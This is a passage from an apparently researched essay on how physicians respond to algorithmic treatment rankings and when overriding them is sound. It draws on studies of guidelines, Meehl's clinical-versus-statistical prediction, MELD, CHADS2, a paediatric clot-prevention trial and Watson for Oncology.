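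Unwritten knowledge is hard for other people to check. Tonelli concedes that experience is prone to several kinds of bias and can lead physicians to false conclusions about whether a treatment worked, and that physicians who rely on it may be slow to adopt better treatments. To defend judgement, he cites a study in which reviewers found only 3% of physicians' departures from guidelines inappropriate, though the reviewers were the physicians' peers.

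### Learning from patients and senior colleagues

Medical students learn early to respect experience. *Medical Personnel*, Freidson's encyclopedia article on the sociology of the profession, describes a study of University of Kansas students published by Becker and colleagues in 1961. The students had adopted two values from their teachers. One was medical responsibility, the idea that the patient's life depends on the physician, who must take the blame for bad results. The other was clinical experience, meaning first-hand contact with patients and disease. Students came to trust this experience above textbooks and even scientifically verified knowledge, and only someone with more experience could win an argument against it.

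These values led students to look for tasks in which a mistake could cause harm and to lose interest in routines they had already mastered. Dermatology and allergy were unpopular because they seemed to involve little danger or little variety.

By these standards, ranking software has little authority. The AI Clinician was trained on thousands of admissions, but it had never examined a patient and could not be held responsible for a death. A young physician taught the Kansas values might well give more weight to a consultant who remembered twenty similar cases. That preference helps explain resistance to ranked lists, but it doesn't show that the consultant's advice is better. Freidson notes, however, that the few available studies found only a weak link between medical education and later performance, and that the setting in which physicians worked seemed to matter more.

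Apprenticeship also provides an argument about skill. Tonelli worries that too much emphasis on appraising research will leave the next generation of clinicians unable or unwilling to exercise judgement. A trainee who always sees the recommended treatment before thinking about the case faces a similar danger, even if every recommendation is correct. But this is an objection to showing the list too soon, which a teacher could avoid by asking the trainee to choose and defend a treatment first.

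### Physicians judged by physicians

Freidson's wider theory concerns who may evaluate medical work. Wolinsky (1988), in *The Professional Dominance Perspective, Revisited*, explains that Freidson defined a profession as an occupation that controls the substance of its own work. Taxi drivers and lighthouse keepers also work largely unsupervised, but only because nobody has much interest in intervening. Physicians have formal institutions that protect them from outside competition and evaluation. The state grants an occupation this autonomy once the public believes that it serves others, and in return it must regulate itself. Medicine gained this autonomy in the United States around 1910.

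A ranked list threatens the arrangement because anyone who can read the record, including managers and insurers, can see when a physician departs from the list. How physicians respond therefore depends largely on who produced the ranking. A physician who followed ONCOCIN, for example, was largely following protocols that colleagues had adopted. If an insurer supplied the same list, physicians could object that outsiders were judging their work.

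Freidson distinguished the profession's autonomy from that of each physician. When the sociologist Marie Haug argued that computerised methods of assessing symptoms were eroding medicine's monopoly on knowledge, he replied that members of the profession decided what knowledge the computers stored. He accepted that individual physicians might have to take more orders, but expected those orders to come from other physicians. His reply applies to MYCIN, whose rules came from specialists, but less well to language models, which companies train on general text without any medical body controlling what they learn.

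Professional autonomy is thus an argument against rankings that outsiders write or enforce, but not against those that physicians have written and can revise. It also does little to show which treatment is better for the patient. Freidson himself thought autonomy was flawed because a profession that answers only to itself can overestimate its knowledge and its members' virtue. He blamed the arrangement for this rather than the people who enter medicine.

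Richard, Mayag and colleagues (2020) worked with the hospitals of Lyon on diagnostic software. In *What does it mean to provide decision support*, they argue that even purely advisory systems can encroach on the role of the expert responsible for the decision. They criticise the "Greek Oracle" model, in which a program questions the physician and then delivers an answer to follow. Designers began to abandon that model in the late 1980s. It partly returned after 2000, when an American report estimated that preventable medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year and governments began to promote guidelines and decision support.

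Richard and colleagues propose that software supply the patient data a physician needs at each point in a consultation and leave the conclusion to the physician. This is reasonable for diagnosis in everyday practice but less helpful for treatment. A clear summary of a patient's blood pressure readings doesn't show how many strokes each of four drugs would prevent. That takes a calculation, and once the software has done it, withholding the ranking protects the physician's role but leaves the physician with less information.

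### The dispute over "cookbook medicine"

Physicians had many of these arguments in the 1990s over evidence-based medicine. *Evidence-Based Medicine* (Evidence-Based Medicine Working Group, 1992) presented it as a new paradigm for medical practice. The paper opens with a 43-year-old man who has just had his first seizure and is worried about having another. Under the old approach, a junior physician repeats what her seniors have told her, that the risk is high, and the patient leaves with a vague sense of dread. Under the new approach, she does a literature search, which takes half an hour and costs $2.68. She can then tell him that his risk of another seizure is 43% to 51% within a year and 51% to 60% within three years, and that it will probably fall below 20% if he goes 18 months without one.

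The group held that experience and an understanding of disease were necessary but often insufficient guides to treatment. It gave much less weight to authority, because physicians could learn to assess the evidence for themselves. Many physicians took this as an attack on clinical judgement. Parker, in *False dichotomies*, describes many commentators who believed that evidence-based medicine threatened clinical freedom, the art of medicine and, by implication, the welfare of patients. Some called it "cookbook medicine", comparing the physician to a cook who follows the same recipe for every diner. *In the Literature* (2011), an article in the AMA's journal of ethics, adds the complaint that some evidence-based measures rely on inadequate and occasionally contradictory information.

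The working group had tried to head off such criticism by listing misinterpretations of its position, including the idea that it ignored experience and intuition. The group considered "cookbook" medicine one of the obstacles to evidence-based medicine. It observed that such medicine appeals to people because they like quick and easy answers, whereas appraising the evidence takes time and effort.

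Four years later, Sackett, Rosenberg and colleagues (1996) gave the best-known reply in *Evidence based medicine*. They defined evidence-based medicine as the integration of individual clinical expertise with the best available external evidence, and said it must also include the patient's choice. Clinicians need expertise to judge whether the evidence applies to a patient, and without it, they wrote, practice risks becoming "tyrannised by evidence". They promised to join any clinicians who resisted cookbook medicine imposed from above. They also answered the suspicion that evidence-based medicine was a plan to cut costs, saying that giving patients the most effective treatments might well raise costs.

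Sackett and colleagues concede a great deal to the critics in this reply, which is also hard to reconcile with Tonelli's later description of the movement as one that deduces a patient's treatment from research results. But they did not explain what a physician should do when expertise and evidence favour different treatments, and Tonelli fairly complains that the movement put little effort into that problem. They also could not control how others used their ideas, and a hospital that rewards physicians for following a guideline pressures them to treat patients alike.

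A ranked list only partly fits what the founders of evidence-based medicine wanted. They wanted physicians to read and assess studies themselves, and a physician who relies on a list skips much of that work. But the working group also expected computers to make summaries of evidence easier to apply in practice. A physician who can trace a ranking to its evidence, and reject it where the evidence doesn't fit the patient, is practising much as Sackett and colleagues described. If a system only lists drugs in order, without reasons, the physician can't judge from the list whether the evidence applies.

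Neither side could show that its approach was better for patients. The working group admitted that it had no definitive evidence of improved outcomes, and doubted that anyone would run the long-term randomised trial needed to get it. Until better evidence appeared, the group recommended the new approach to physicians who found the reasoning compelling, and to sceptics who thought it harmless and more "exciting and fun".

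### Why physicians did not follow guidelines

Cabana, Rand and colleagues (1999), in *Why Don't Physicians Follow Clinical Practice Guidelines?*, looked at how common such objections were. From 5,658 titles they selected 76 publications, which included 120 surveys with 293 questions about possible barriers. They sorted the barriers into seven kinds:

- not knowing that the guideline exists
- not knowing what it recommends
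- disagreeing with it
- doubting one's ability to carry it out
- doubting that it will produce the desired result
- habit
- external obstacles, such as lack of time or a patient's refusal

On all 14 survey questions about whether guidelines were oversimplified or "cookbook", at least 10% of physicians said that they were. At least 10% also objected to a loss of autonomy on 11 of the 13 questions about it. But 10% is a low threshold, which an objection can meet even if 90% of physicians reject it. In one survey, only 7% thought that guidelines would reduce their autonomy.

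Physicians also objected more to guidelines in general than to particular ones. Disagreement reached the 10% threshold on 41 of 43 questions about guidelines in general (95%), but on only 29 of 47 about specific guidelines (62%). The two sets of questions came from different surveys, so part of the gap may reflect who answered and what they were asked. Still, Cabana and colleagues advise caution in applying general attitudes to specific guidelines. A physician who dislikes the idea of ranked lists may not object to the list for a particular patient.

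Many of the barriers had nothing to do with tradition. In 36 of 46 surveys, at least a tenth of physicians didn't know that the guideline existed. Most of the surveys (70 of 120) examined only one kind of barrier, so they could not show whether loss of autonomy mattered more than, say, lack of time. Nearly all the surveys used closed questions, which could detect only the barriers that the researchers had thought of. Cabana and colleagues mention fear of standing out as a barrier that no survey had investigated.

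Doubts about the result are especially relevant to lists such as CV Wizard's. Cabana and colleagues report that counselling smokers may raise the proportion who quit from 3% to only 5%. This is valuable across a population, but a physician who counsels 100 smokers will see about 95 carry on smoking. For the man whose risk would fall by 10 points if he quit, counselling that raises his chance of quitting by two percentage points would lower his risk by about 0.2 points on average. A blood-pressure drug that he is willing to take could easily lower it more. A physician who passes over the first item on the list may therefore be correctly judging what the consultation can achieve.

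### What physicians wanted from a computer consultant

Guidelines are written for groups of patients, while programs such as MYCIN advised on one patient at a time. In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) asked physicians what they expected and would demand of such programs. Of the 146 physicians in their sample, 85 had registered for a course on medical computing at Stanford. The other 61 were the 41% who replied from a random sample of 149 physicians in Stanford's clinical faculty and affiliated practices.

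Physicians rated 15 possible demands from −2 to +2, where a positive score meant that they considered the feature important. The table shows nine of the demands.

| A consultation program should… | Average rating |
|---|---|
| explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | +1.42 |
| be available at any time and place | +1.14 |
| display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | +0.99 |
| display common sense | +0.75 |
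| simulate physicians' thought processes | +0.64 |
| demand little effort to learn or use | +0.35 |
| never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 |

The physicians rated a program's ability to explain its advice highest and its becoming the standard of practice lowest. On average, they did not insist that a program be free of error. Their answers fit an objection to binding or unexplained advice much better than an objection to computer advice itself.

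Physicians also answered a set of questions about the likely effects of such programs. On balance, they thought it unlikely that the programs would lead to cookbook medicine and weaken judgement, or threaten their self-image. They were more inclined to expect greater government control, higher costs and patients who blamed the computer for errors. But opinions varied widely, and the answers about cookbook medicine were among the most varied in the set, so a fair number of physicians probably did expect it. Physicians in private practice were less optimistic than academics, and surgeons accepted fewer uses of computers than physicians in medical specialties did.

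After the course, participants knew more about computing and demanded more of consultation programs, but their expectations hardly changed. Only half of them completed the second questionnaire. The result suggests that teaching physicians how such systems work may lead them to demand more of the systems without making them more willing to use them.

Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a program that gave dogmatic advice, however accurate it was. That goes further than their data, because they surveyed physicians about what they wanted and did not observe anyone rejecting a program. The physicians could rate only the features on the questionnaire, and Shortliffe had led the development of MYCIN, a program that could explain its reasoning. *Why doctors don't use computers* comes closer to measuring behaviour, because it found that attitudes significantly affected how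 much physicians used a hospital information system. It also found that practising physicians were more concerned than students or residents about how computers would affect their professional role.

### Professional identity and AI advice

More recent research treats such concerns as threats to professional identity, the way people define themselves through their work. *Perceived Trust and Professional Identity Threat in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Ackerhans, 2025) tested which features of a system provoke these threats. Each of the 292 participants read one of eight randomly assigned descriptions of AI Med Predict, a fictitious program that warned of a patient's high risk of developing sepsis within 48 hours. The descriptions varied in whether the program explained the risk score, whether it recommended specific preventive steps or only called for prevention in general,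 and whether it required the user's signature.

Participants then rated how much they trusted the program and how much it threatened their identity, for example by reducing their control over clinical decisions. The average threat rating was only 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 5. Requiring a signature raised that rating by about a third of a point in the main analysis. Specific advice was the feature most like a treatment recommendation, yet it increased trust and had no significant effect on threat.

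The results for explanation were less clear. Explaining the score raised trust by about half a point, and participants with more trust felt slightly less threatened. In the main analysis, explanation was also directly linked to greater threat, perhaps because participants could see how much of a physician's reasoning the program could do, but a simpler analysis found no significant overall effect (p = 0.43). The experiment is therefore good evidence that explanations build trust, but only weak evidence that they make physicians feel replaceable.

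The experiment also provides little evidence about experienced physicians, because 278 of the 292 participants were medical students and just eight were physicians. Students have spent less time building the professional identity that the program might threaten, and no participant had to use the program with a real patient. Together, the three features and the participants' personal characteristics explained only about 7% of the variation in threat.

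### A ranking that physicians accepted

Physicians have accepted an algorithm that ranks patients for liver transplants. Since February 2002, the American transplant system has used a score called MELD (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease) to decide which adults on the waiting list should be offered a liver first. The original formula used three blood tests:

MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

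Bilirubin and INR, a measure of how slowly the blood clots, indicate how badly the liver is failing. Creatinine indicates how well the kidneys are working. A patient with a bilirubin of 4 mg/dL, an INR of 1.8 and a creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL scores 22. A patient with values of 2, 1.5 and 1 scores 14. The first patient is more likely to die within three months without a transplant, and so ranks higher.

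MELD has features that physicians criticise in treatment rankings. It applies the experience of a group to an individual, and it does not account for how ill the patient looks. It also leaves physicians far less discretion than most treatment advice does. Transplant physicians did not reject it, which suggests that these features alone do not make an algorithm unacceptable.

Scarcity is the main reason they did not. When one liver becomes available, many patients need it, and each has a physician whose duty is to that patient. These duties conflict, so physicians need a common rule for deciding who comes first. The previous rule relied partly on waiting time and partly on physicians' own grading of signs such as confusion and fluid in the abdomen. A physician who wanted to help a patient could exaggerate those signs, but would find it much harder to alter a blood test. A binding score therefore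 protects each physician's patients from other physicians' advocacy. Making physicians obey a ranked list of blood-pressure drugs would have no such benefit, because one patient's prescription seldom leaves less for another.

MELD's prediction is also easier to check than a treatment ranking, because researchers can count how many patients with a given score die while waiting. Such checks have shown, for example, that women were at a disadvantage because creatinine tends to understate their kidney disease. A 2023 revision corrected for this by giving women extra points.

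Control over the score stayed largely within the profession. Physicians developed the formula, and boards of transplant specialists can give a patient higher priority when the score understates the danger, as it may with liver cancer. The profession acted partly under pressure from the federal government, which wanted livers to go to the patients in most urgent need. But MELD left the choice of treatment with physicians and patients, who still decide together whether to seek a transplant. When a liver is offered to a patient at the top of the list, the transplant team can turn it down and wait for a better one.

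## Who is right when the physician and the list disagree

Researchers can check the predictions of formulas such as MELD against real outcomes. For about a century, psychologists have also compared formulas with experts predicting the same outcomes, and the formulas have usually done at least as well. This is evidence against overriding a ranked list because a physician believes they have noticed something it leaves out. But most of these studies tested predictions, and studies of treatment choices have had more mixed results.

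### Clinical and statistical prediction

In 1954 Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared how well experts and formulas predict the same outcome from the same facts about a person. The expert weighs the facts informally, while the formula combines them by a fixed rule. A formula can include facts that aren't numbers, such as a nurse's note that a patient is withdrawn. About 20 such comparisons existed by 1954, and in every one the formula did as well as the experts or better (Grove and Meehl, 1996, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*).

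One of these early studies, by Wittman in 1941, tested predictions of how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock treatment. Wittman drew up a scale of 30 items from patients' histories and psychiatric examinations, and weighted the items by judgement, based on earlier research. The hospital's psychiatrists made their own predictions before treatment began. Among patients who went into remission, the scale had predicted the result correctly for 90% and the psychiatrists for 52%. Among those who did not improve, the figures were 85% and 49%. Across all 343 patients, the figures work out to about 81% and 45%.

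In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues combined 136 studies of health and behaviour, covering diagnosis, prognosis, treatment recommendations and other matters such as parole. They counted a study as favouring the formula or the experts only if the difference in accuracy was at least about as large as that between 50% and 60% of predictions correct. By that standard, 64 studies favoured the formula, 8 favoured the experts and 64 found them roughly equal. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate.

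The experts had more information than the formula in most of the studies, and less in none. Their training and experience made almost no difference. The eight studies in which the experts did better had nothing obvious in common, so they did not identify a branch of medicine in which physicians reliably do better. Grove and Meehl argue that a tie should count for the formula because formulas are cheaper. That is a fair argument for an administrator, but a tie gives a physician no reason to expect the formula to predict better.

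Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that the result follows almost automatically from judging predictions by their average success. Suppose that 100 patients have identical data and 70 of them will recover. A formula that predicts recovery for everyone is right 70 times. A physician who predicts recovery for 70 patients and death for 30, but cannot tell which patients are which, will be right about 58 times (49 of the recoveries and 9 of the deaths). In general, the average score of a set of predictions is:

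average score = Σ (n ÷ N) × [q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0)]

The sum runs over groups of patients with identical data, where n is the size of a group, N is the total number of patients, q is the share of the group who have the outcome, and S is the score for predicting p when the outcome occurs (1) or does not (0). The best prediction for each group depends only on q, which can be estimated from past patients' records. A physician can beat a good estimate of q only with information missing from the data.

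Recht also limits the argument to questions with a short list of possible answers, facts that a computer can read, and a future that resembles the past. Medical risk scores may stay unchanged for decades, although they can lose their accuracy within a few years. Meehl himself thought that open-ended questions required a clinician.

### The broken leg

Meehl allowed for one kind of exception. Suppose a formula gives Professor X an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but a researcher then learns that he has broken his thigh bone and is in a hip cast. The researcher should obviously ignore the formula. Physicians who override a recommendation often believe they have found a similar fact about their patient.

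Grove and Meehl argued that physicians who depart from a formula cannot usually be right more often than wrong, because physicians hardly ever outperform formulas in the studies. Suppose a physician and a formula make the same 100 yes-or-no predictions and disagree on 20. On the other 80, they are both right or both wrong, so only the disagreements affect which is more accurate. If the physician were right in 12 of the 20, the formula would be right in 8, and the physician would have four more correct predictions overall.

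That conclusion covers every disagreement, including those that involve no special fact. Physicians may weigh the same facts differently from one day to the next. Suppose 4 of the 20 disagreements involve a real "broken leg" and the physician is right in all 4, but is right in only 5 of the other 16. The formula is then right in 11 of the 20, even though every broken-leg override was correct. Grove and Meehl recognised this possibility and suggested that clinicians keep overriding the formula in clear cases but set a high threshold for doing so. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested the idea.

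They also explained that the cinema example is persuasive because anyone can see a hip cast and everyone knows what it prevents. A physician's impression that a patient is too frail for a drug is less certain, because another physician might not share it and frail patients may still benefit from the drug.

### From predicting outcomes to choosing treatments

Some clinicians objected that they wanted to change what happens to patients, not to predict it. Grove and Meehl replied that anyone who chooses a treatment relies on a prediction about its effects. They were right, but the choice requires at least two predictions, one for each option. A formula that accurately predicts how patients fare under their usual care does not predict how they would fare under each option.

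Suppose a drug would lower patient A's risk of stroke from 20% to 18% and patient B's from 10% to 4%. A formula that predicts strokes would correctly rate A as at higher risk, but B would benefit three times as much from the drug.

*From algorithms to action* (2022) explains that outcome prediction models assume physicians will keep treating patients as they did in the past. A model can therefore pass accuracy tests and still harm patients once physicians use it to choose treatments. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) shows how this harm could go unnoticed. If hospitals have treated one group of cancer patients poorly, an accurate model will predict that similar patients will die early. Physicians who reserve treatment for patients with better prospects will then withhold it from this group, and the patients will die as predicted. The model will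 still look accurate, so the hospital may consider it a success. In simulations, this happened even without extreme treatment effects.

Meehl's evidence is a better reason to trust a risk score than to trust a ranked list of treatments. To find out whether an override helped a patient, researchers need to estimate what each option would have done for that patient. Randomised trials are the best source for these estimates.

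### Departures from a guideline on blood thinners

Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2020), in *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*, used trials in this way to study atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes. About 5% of untreated patients have a stroke each year. The blood thinner warfarin prevents about two-thirds of these strokes but more than doubles the risk of major bleeding. From 2006, American guidelines based the decision to prescribe a blood thinner on a score called CHADS2. A patient gets one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two points for a previous stroke. The guidelines recommended a blood thinner for patients with two points or more, and accepted aspirin alone for most others. This is advice about one drug rather than a ranked list, but it also raises the question of whether physicians who depart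 from it are right.

The economists examined the records of 113,270 newly diagnosed patients and nearly 5,800 physicians in the US veterans' health system between 2002 and 2013. They counted a physician as aware of the score from the first clinical note that mentioned it. Before then, physicians prescribed a blood thinner to about half their patients, and the rate varied little with the score. Afterwards, prescribing fell by 4.7 percentage points for patients with low scores and rose by only 1.7 points for those with higher scores. Physicians who knew about the score still departed from the guideline in more than 40% of cases.

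To find out whether these departures helped, Abaluck and colleagues estimated how much each patient stood to gain or lose from treatment:

1. They pooled patient records from eight trials that had randomly assigned people to a blood thinner or to a control group.
2. They used a machine-learning method called a causal forest, which repeatedly divides patients by characteristics such as age, blood pressure and past heart attacks, and compares treated with untreated patients in each group. Averaging over many such divisions gives an estimated effect for each combination of characteristics.
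3. They checked whether estimates from some trials predicted the effects in a trial they had left out. On a measure where 1 means that predicted and actual differences match, the result was 1.03 for strokes and 1.15 for bleeds, with fairly wide margins of error.
4. They applied the estimates to the veterans. For the tenth of patients who stood to gain most, treatment would lower the yearly risk of stroke by at least 8.3 percentage points. For the tenth who stood to gain least, it would lower the risk by no more than 1.7 points.

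CHADS2 accounted for only a quarter of this variation in benefit, so physicians had plenty of room to improve on it. But among patients with the same score, the expected reduction in strokes had almost no bearing on who received the drug, which suggests that physicians could not recognise who would benefit most.

Physicians took some account of the risk of bleeding. But their willingness to treat fell as patients' age rose above 75, although the number of strokes prevented per bleed caused stayed roughly constant with age. The table shows what different ways of choosing patients would achieve in a year, based on the study's simulations and converted to numbers per 10,000 patients. Treating all 10,000 would prevent 400 strokes and cause 277 bleeds.

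| How patients are chosen for treatment | Strokes prevented | Bleeds caused |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 194 | 134 |
| By physicians, as in the records | 199 | 134 |
| By physicians who all know about CHADS2 | 205 | 137 |
| Strictly from the highest CHADS2 score down | 224 | 134 |
| Same, with the five CHADS2 factors reweighted | 248 | 134 |
| Strictly by strokes prevented per bleed caused | 292 | 134 |

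Physicians' choices were barely better than random. Teaching every physician about the score would have helped a little, and following it strictly would have helped much more. The best rule would have prevented 47% more strokes than the physicians did, but they did not have access to it at the time.

The result assumes that physicians were not acting on important information missing from the trials. Abaluck and colleagues tested the usual explanations by adding records of dizziness, earlier injuries, Parkinson's disease, alcohol abuse, previous bleeds and the likelihood that a patient would keep up with monitoring. These factors explained very little of the variation in who received treatment, which is strong evidence against the claim that physicians were skilfully tailoring treatment to each patient's risks.

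The study is weaker evidence that the physicians were at fault every time. It relied on prescription records, so it couldn't distinguish patients who refused warfarin from those whose physicians never offered it. Abaluck and colleagues also concede that treating fewer old people could make sense if a bleed, relative to a stroke, is worse for them than for younger patients.

A score can also be wrong. CHA2DS2-VASc, a revised score introduced in 2010, added a point for vascular disease. In the simulations, strict use of the new score prevented fewer strokes than strict use of the old one for the same number of bleeds, because the new score gave vascular disease too much weight. A physician who discounted that extra point would have improved on the official advice.

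### Clot prevention in hospitalised children

A trial at Vanderbilt University's children's hospital in Nashville tested recommendations based on accurate predictions of the risk of blood clots. Children in hospital sometimes develop dangerous clots, especially if they have a central line, a tube that runs into a large vein. The hospital's model estimated each child's risk daily from their electronic record. *Use of a real-time risk-prediction model to identify pediatric patients at risk*, the trial's protocol, noted that no model of this kind had yet improved patients' outcomes in routine care.

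*Model-Guided Decision-Making for Thromboprophylaxis and Hospital-Acquired Thromboembolic Events Among Hospitalized Children* (Walker, French and colleagues, 2023) covers 17,427 hospital stays between November 2020 and January 2022. A computer randomly assigned each stay to usual care or to the model-guided group. When a child in the model-guided group had an estimated blood clot risk of 2.5% or more, a specialist in blood disorders reviewed the record. If the child seemed suitable, the specialist phoned or visited the team in charge and recommended a preventive dose of heparin, a blood thinner. The team did not see the model's estimate but could ask which of the child's characteristics had raised it.

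The model predicted well. In the usual-care group, it flagged 86% of the children who developed clots and 10% of those who did not. In the model-guided group, 974 stays reached the threshold, but the specialists reviewed only 490 because they did not work on the trial at weekends or on holidays. They judged 203 of those children unsuitable for heparin, for reasons such as very premature birth, upcoming surgery and a high risk of bleeding. They recommended heparin for the other 287, and the teams started it for 74 (25.8%).

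When teams declined, they said that the child was about to go home, that staff would probably remove the central line within 24 hours, or that another specialist had advised against heparin. Several teams also feared bleeding. Among the 74 treated children, three had minor bleeds and none had a major one. Walker and colleagues considered this result and earlier research reassuring. But a true rate of major bleeding as high as 4% could still have produced none among so few children.

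Children in the model-guided group did not have fewer clots than those under usual care. Clots developed in 77 of 8,717 stays (0.9%) with the model and 58 of 8,710 (0.7%) without it. The difference of 2.2 per 1,000 stays (95% confidence interval, 0.4 fewer to 4.8 more) may be due to chance.

The teams' reluctance to follow the advice is unlikely to be the main reason for the result, although Walker and colleagues say it is. By their own figures, only 9 of the 77 clots occurred in the 213 children whose teams had declined heparin. Even if heparin had prevented all nine, the model-guided group would still have had 68 clots, ten more than the usual-care group. Another 55 clots occurred in children who had reached the risk threshold but for whom the specialists had never recommended heparin, because either nobody reviewed the record or the child was unsuitable.

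The results do not show that declining the advice was harmful. Clots developed in 9.5% of the children whose teams followed the advice (7 of 74) and 4.2% of those whose teams did not (9 of 213). The teams may have chosen to treat the children at greatest risk, so this difference does not mean that heparin caused clots. After adjustment for predicted risk, neither group differed clearly from similar children under usual care.

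The teams also had reason to doubt the treatment. Faustino and Raffini (2017), in *Prevention of Hospital-Acquired Venous Thromboembolism in Children*, reported that blood thinners prevent clots in certain groups of adults, but that randomised trials in children had not shown that they prevent clots associated with central lines. Walker told Vanderbilt Health, the medical centre's news service, that paediatrics had no standard way to lower the risk. The model could identify children at risk, but nobody had good evidence that the recommended drug would protect them, so a physician could reasonably believe the prediction and still reject the advice.

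Some of the stated reasons also resemble Meehl's broken leg. A team can easily check whether a child is going home tomorrow, and if so, a preventive drug has little time to work in hospital. The specialists had already tried to exclude children who would leave within 24 hours, but the bedside teams may have had more recent information. Some teams may also have responded to the warning in another way, such as by removing a central line sooner. The study did not count this as following the advice, although it could have protected the child.

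A new trial will test similar advice where the evidence for treatment is stronger, so physicians who decline to follow it will need better reasons than those in the children's hospital did. *AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support to Reduce Hospital-Acquired Venous Thromboembolism* (Walsh, Long and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial's alerts, which recommend clot prevention for high-risk adults in hospital who are not already receiving it and have no medical reason to avoid it.

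### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology came closer to producing a ranked list than either of these systems. Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York, trained it to classify treatments for a patient as recommended, for consideration, or not recommended. Researchers in several countries then measured how often it agreed with local physicians, usually counting a match if the physician's choice fell into either of the first two groups.

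Arriaga, Hekmat and colleagues (2020) reviewed these studies for breast cancer and for cervical and ovarian cancer. Juacaba, Rocha and colleagues (2020) examined thyroid cancer at a hospital in Brazil. At Bumrungrad International Hospital in Thailand, Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues had a panel of oncologists compare Watson's options with the treatments patients had received (*Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions*).

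| Cancer | Country | Patients or cases | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast (10 studies) | China, India, Thailand | 4,703 | 67.4% on average (range 55% to 98%) |
| Cervical and ovarian (5 studies) | China, Thailand | 635 | 77.2% on average |
| Thyroid | Brazil | 83 | 73.5% |
| Breast, lung, colon and rectal | Thailand | 313 | About 60% identical or equally acceptable |

Watson's recommendations matched those of tumour boards, groups of specialists who discuss each patient together, more often than those of individual physicians. For breast cancer, agreement averaged 88.2% with boards and 61.5% with individual physicians. Arriaga and colleagues take this as a point in Watson's favour, since boards may make better decisions. But the figures mostly come from different hospitals and patients, so part of the gap may not reflect the quality of the decisions.

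Even high concordance does not show that the advice is correct. Suppose physicians choose the best treatment for 80 of 100 patients. System X recommends the same treatment for those 80 and the best treatment for the other 20. System Y matches all 20 of the physicians' mistakes and 60 of their good decisions, but recommends a worse treatment for the remaining 20 patients. Both systems have a concordance of 80%, but X is right for all 100 patients and Y for only 60.

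Disagreement is no easier to interpret. When researchers at Bumrungrad had a reason for a mismatch, either the oncologist or patient preferred another treatment or Watson's choice was unavailable. A Thai physician who prescribes another drug because Watson's choice is unavailable hasn't made a medical error, and the recommendation isn't an error for patients who could get the drug.

Blinded panels can help show which side was right. In an earlier blinded analysis of 321 treatment choices at Bumrungrad, the panel found 23% of Watson's options unacceptable, compared with 15% of the physicians' treatments. The difference was statistically significant only for lung cancer. In the later comparison of 313 cases, the panel accepted both treatments but preferred one in 32 cases, choosing Watson's in 18 and the physician's in 14. Neither result shows that physicians should generally have deferred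 to Watson. Suwanvecho and colleagues also defined an acceptable treatment as one that fitted the hospital's own practices, so the panel was judging conformity as much as quality.

The Brazilian panel, by contrast, preferred Watson's advice in all 22 cases where Watson and the physician had disagreed. But the physicians had treated these patients between July 2018 and June 2019, and the researchers did not enter the cases into Watson until January 2020, so Watson may have benefited from evidence that the physicians did not yet have. The panel could also choose from all of Watson's options, but it had only one treatment plan from the physician in each case.

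A system with high average concordance can also give rare but dangerous advice. In July 2018, the health news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations from Watson. In one test case, the system suggested a drug that can cause severe bleeding for a fictitious lung cancer patient who was already bleeding severely. A system could give such advice to one patient in a hundred and still have a concordance of 90%, and the physician would be right to override it for that patient. None of the concordance studies above measured whether patients lived longer when their physicians followed Watson's advice.

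### When an override is likely to be sound

An override is most likely to be sound when it rests on a fact that others can check and the system did not use, such as a child's discharge the next morning or an allergy missing from the record. A feeling that "this patient is different" is much weaker support. Meehl responded to such feelings by asking how often the clinician had been right in similar cases before, a question few physicians could answer.

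The fact must also change what the treatment would do for the patient. An 82-year-old with atrial fibrillation is more likely than a younger patient to bleed on warfarin, but also more likely to have a stroke without it. So age alone was a poor reason to withhold the drug from the veterans. A factor that raised the risk of bleeding but not of stroke would be a better reason.

How certain a physician needs to be before overriding a recommendation depends on the evidence for it. If large trials support the top-ranked treatment in similar patients, only a clear and important exception justifies choosing another. A physician needs less reason to override advice based on a predicted risk alone, on an old formula, or on treatments that few past patients received, such as some of the doses the AI Clinician recommended. A physician also needs less reason when the system is known to perform worse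 for similar patients, as one sepsis model did in complex cases.

A patient's wishes can also justify an override, as they did for the man who would take a blood-pressure tablet but would not stop smoking. It helps to record this reason separately, because a later reviewer may otherwise mistake the patient's choice for a physician's error.

To find out whether their physicians' overrides are sound, hospitals could check them against treatment effects from randomised trials, as Abaluck and colleagues did. They could also show the recommendations for a random half of patients, hide them for the rest, and compare outcomes. That would show whether patients benefit when physicians see the advice and remain free to reject it. Comparing patients whose physicians followed the advice with those whose physicians did not is unreliable on its own. In the Vanderbilt trial, that comparison would have made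 heparin look harmful.

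## How physicians respond to a ranked list in experiments

Experiments can avoid such misleading comparisons because researchers can randomly assign the advice each participant sees, include wrong advice on purpose, and have experts rate the possible treatments beforehand. Most of these experiments are vignette studies, in which participants make decisions about written cases instead of real patients. They measure how often physicians reject good advice or follow bad advice, and how much the software's presentation of the advice affects these rates.

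### Two opposite errors

Algorithm aversion means rejecting advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person, often after seeing the algorithm err. Physicians who do this lose the benefit of good recommendations. Over-reliance means following a system's advice when it is wrong and one's own judgement would have been better.

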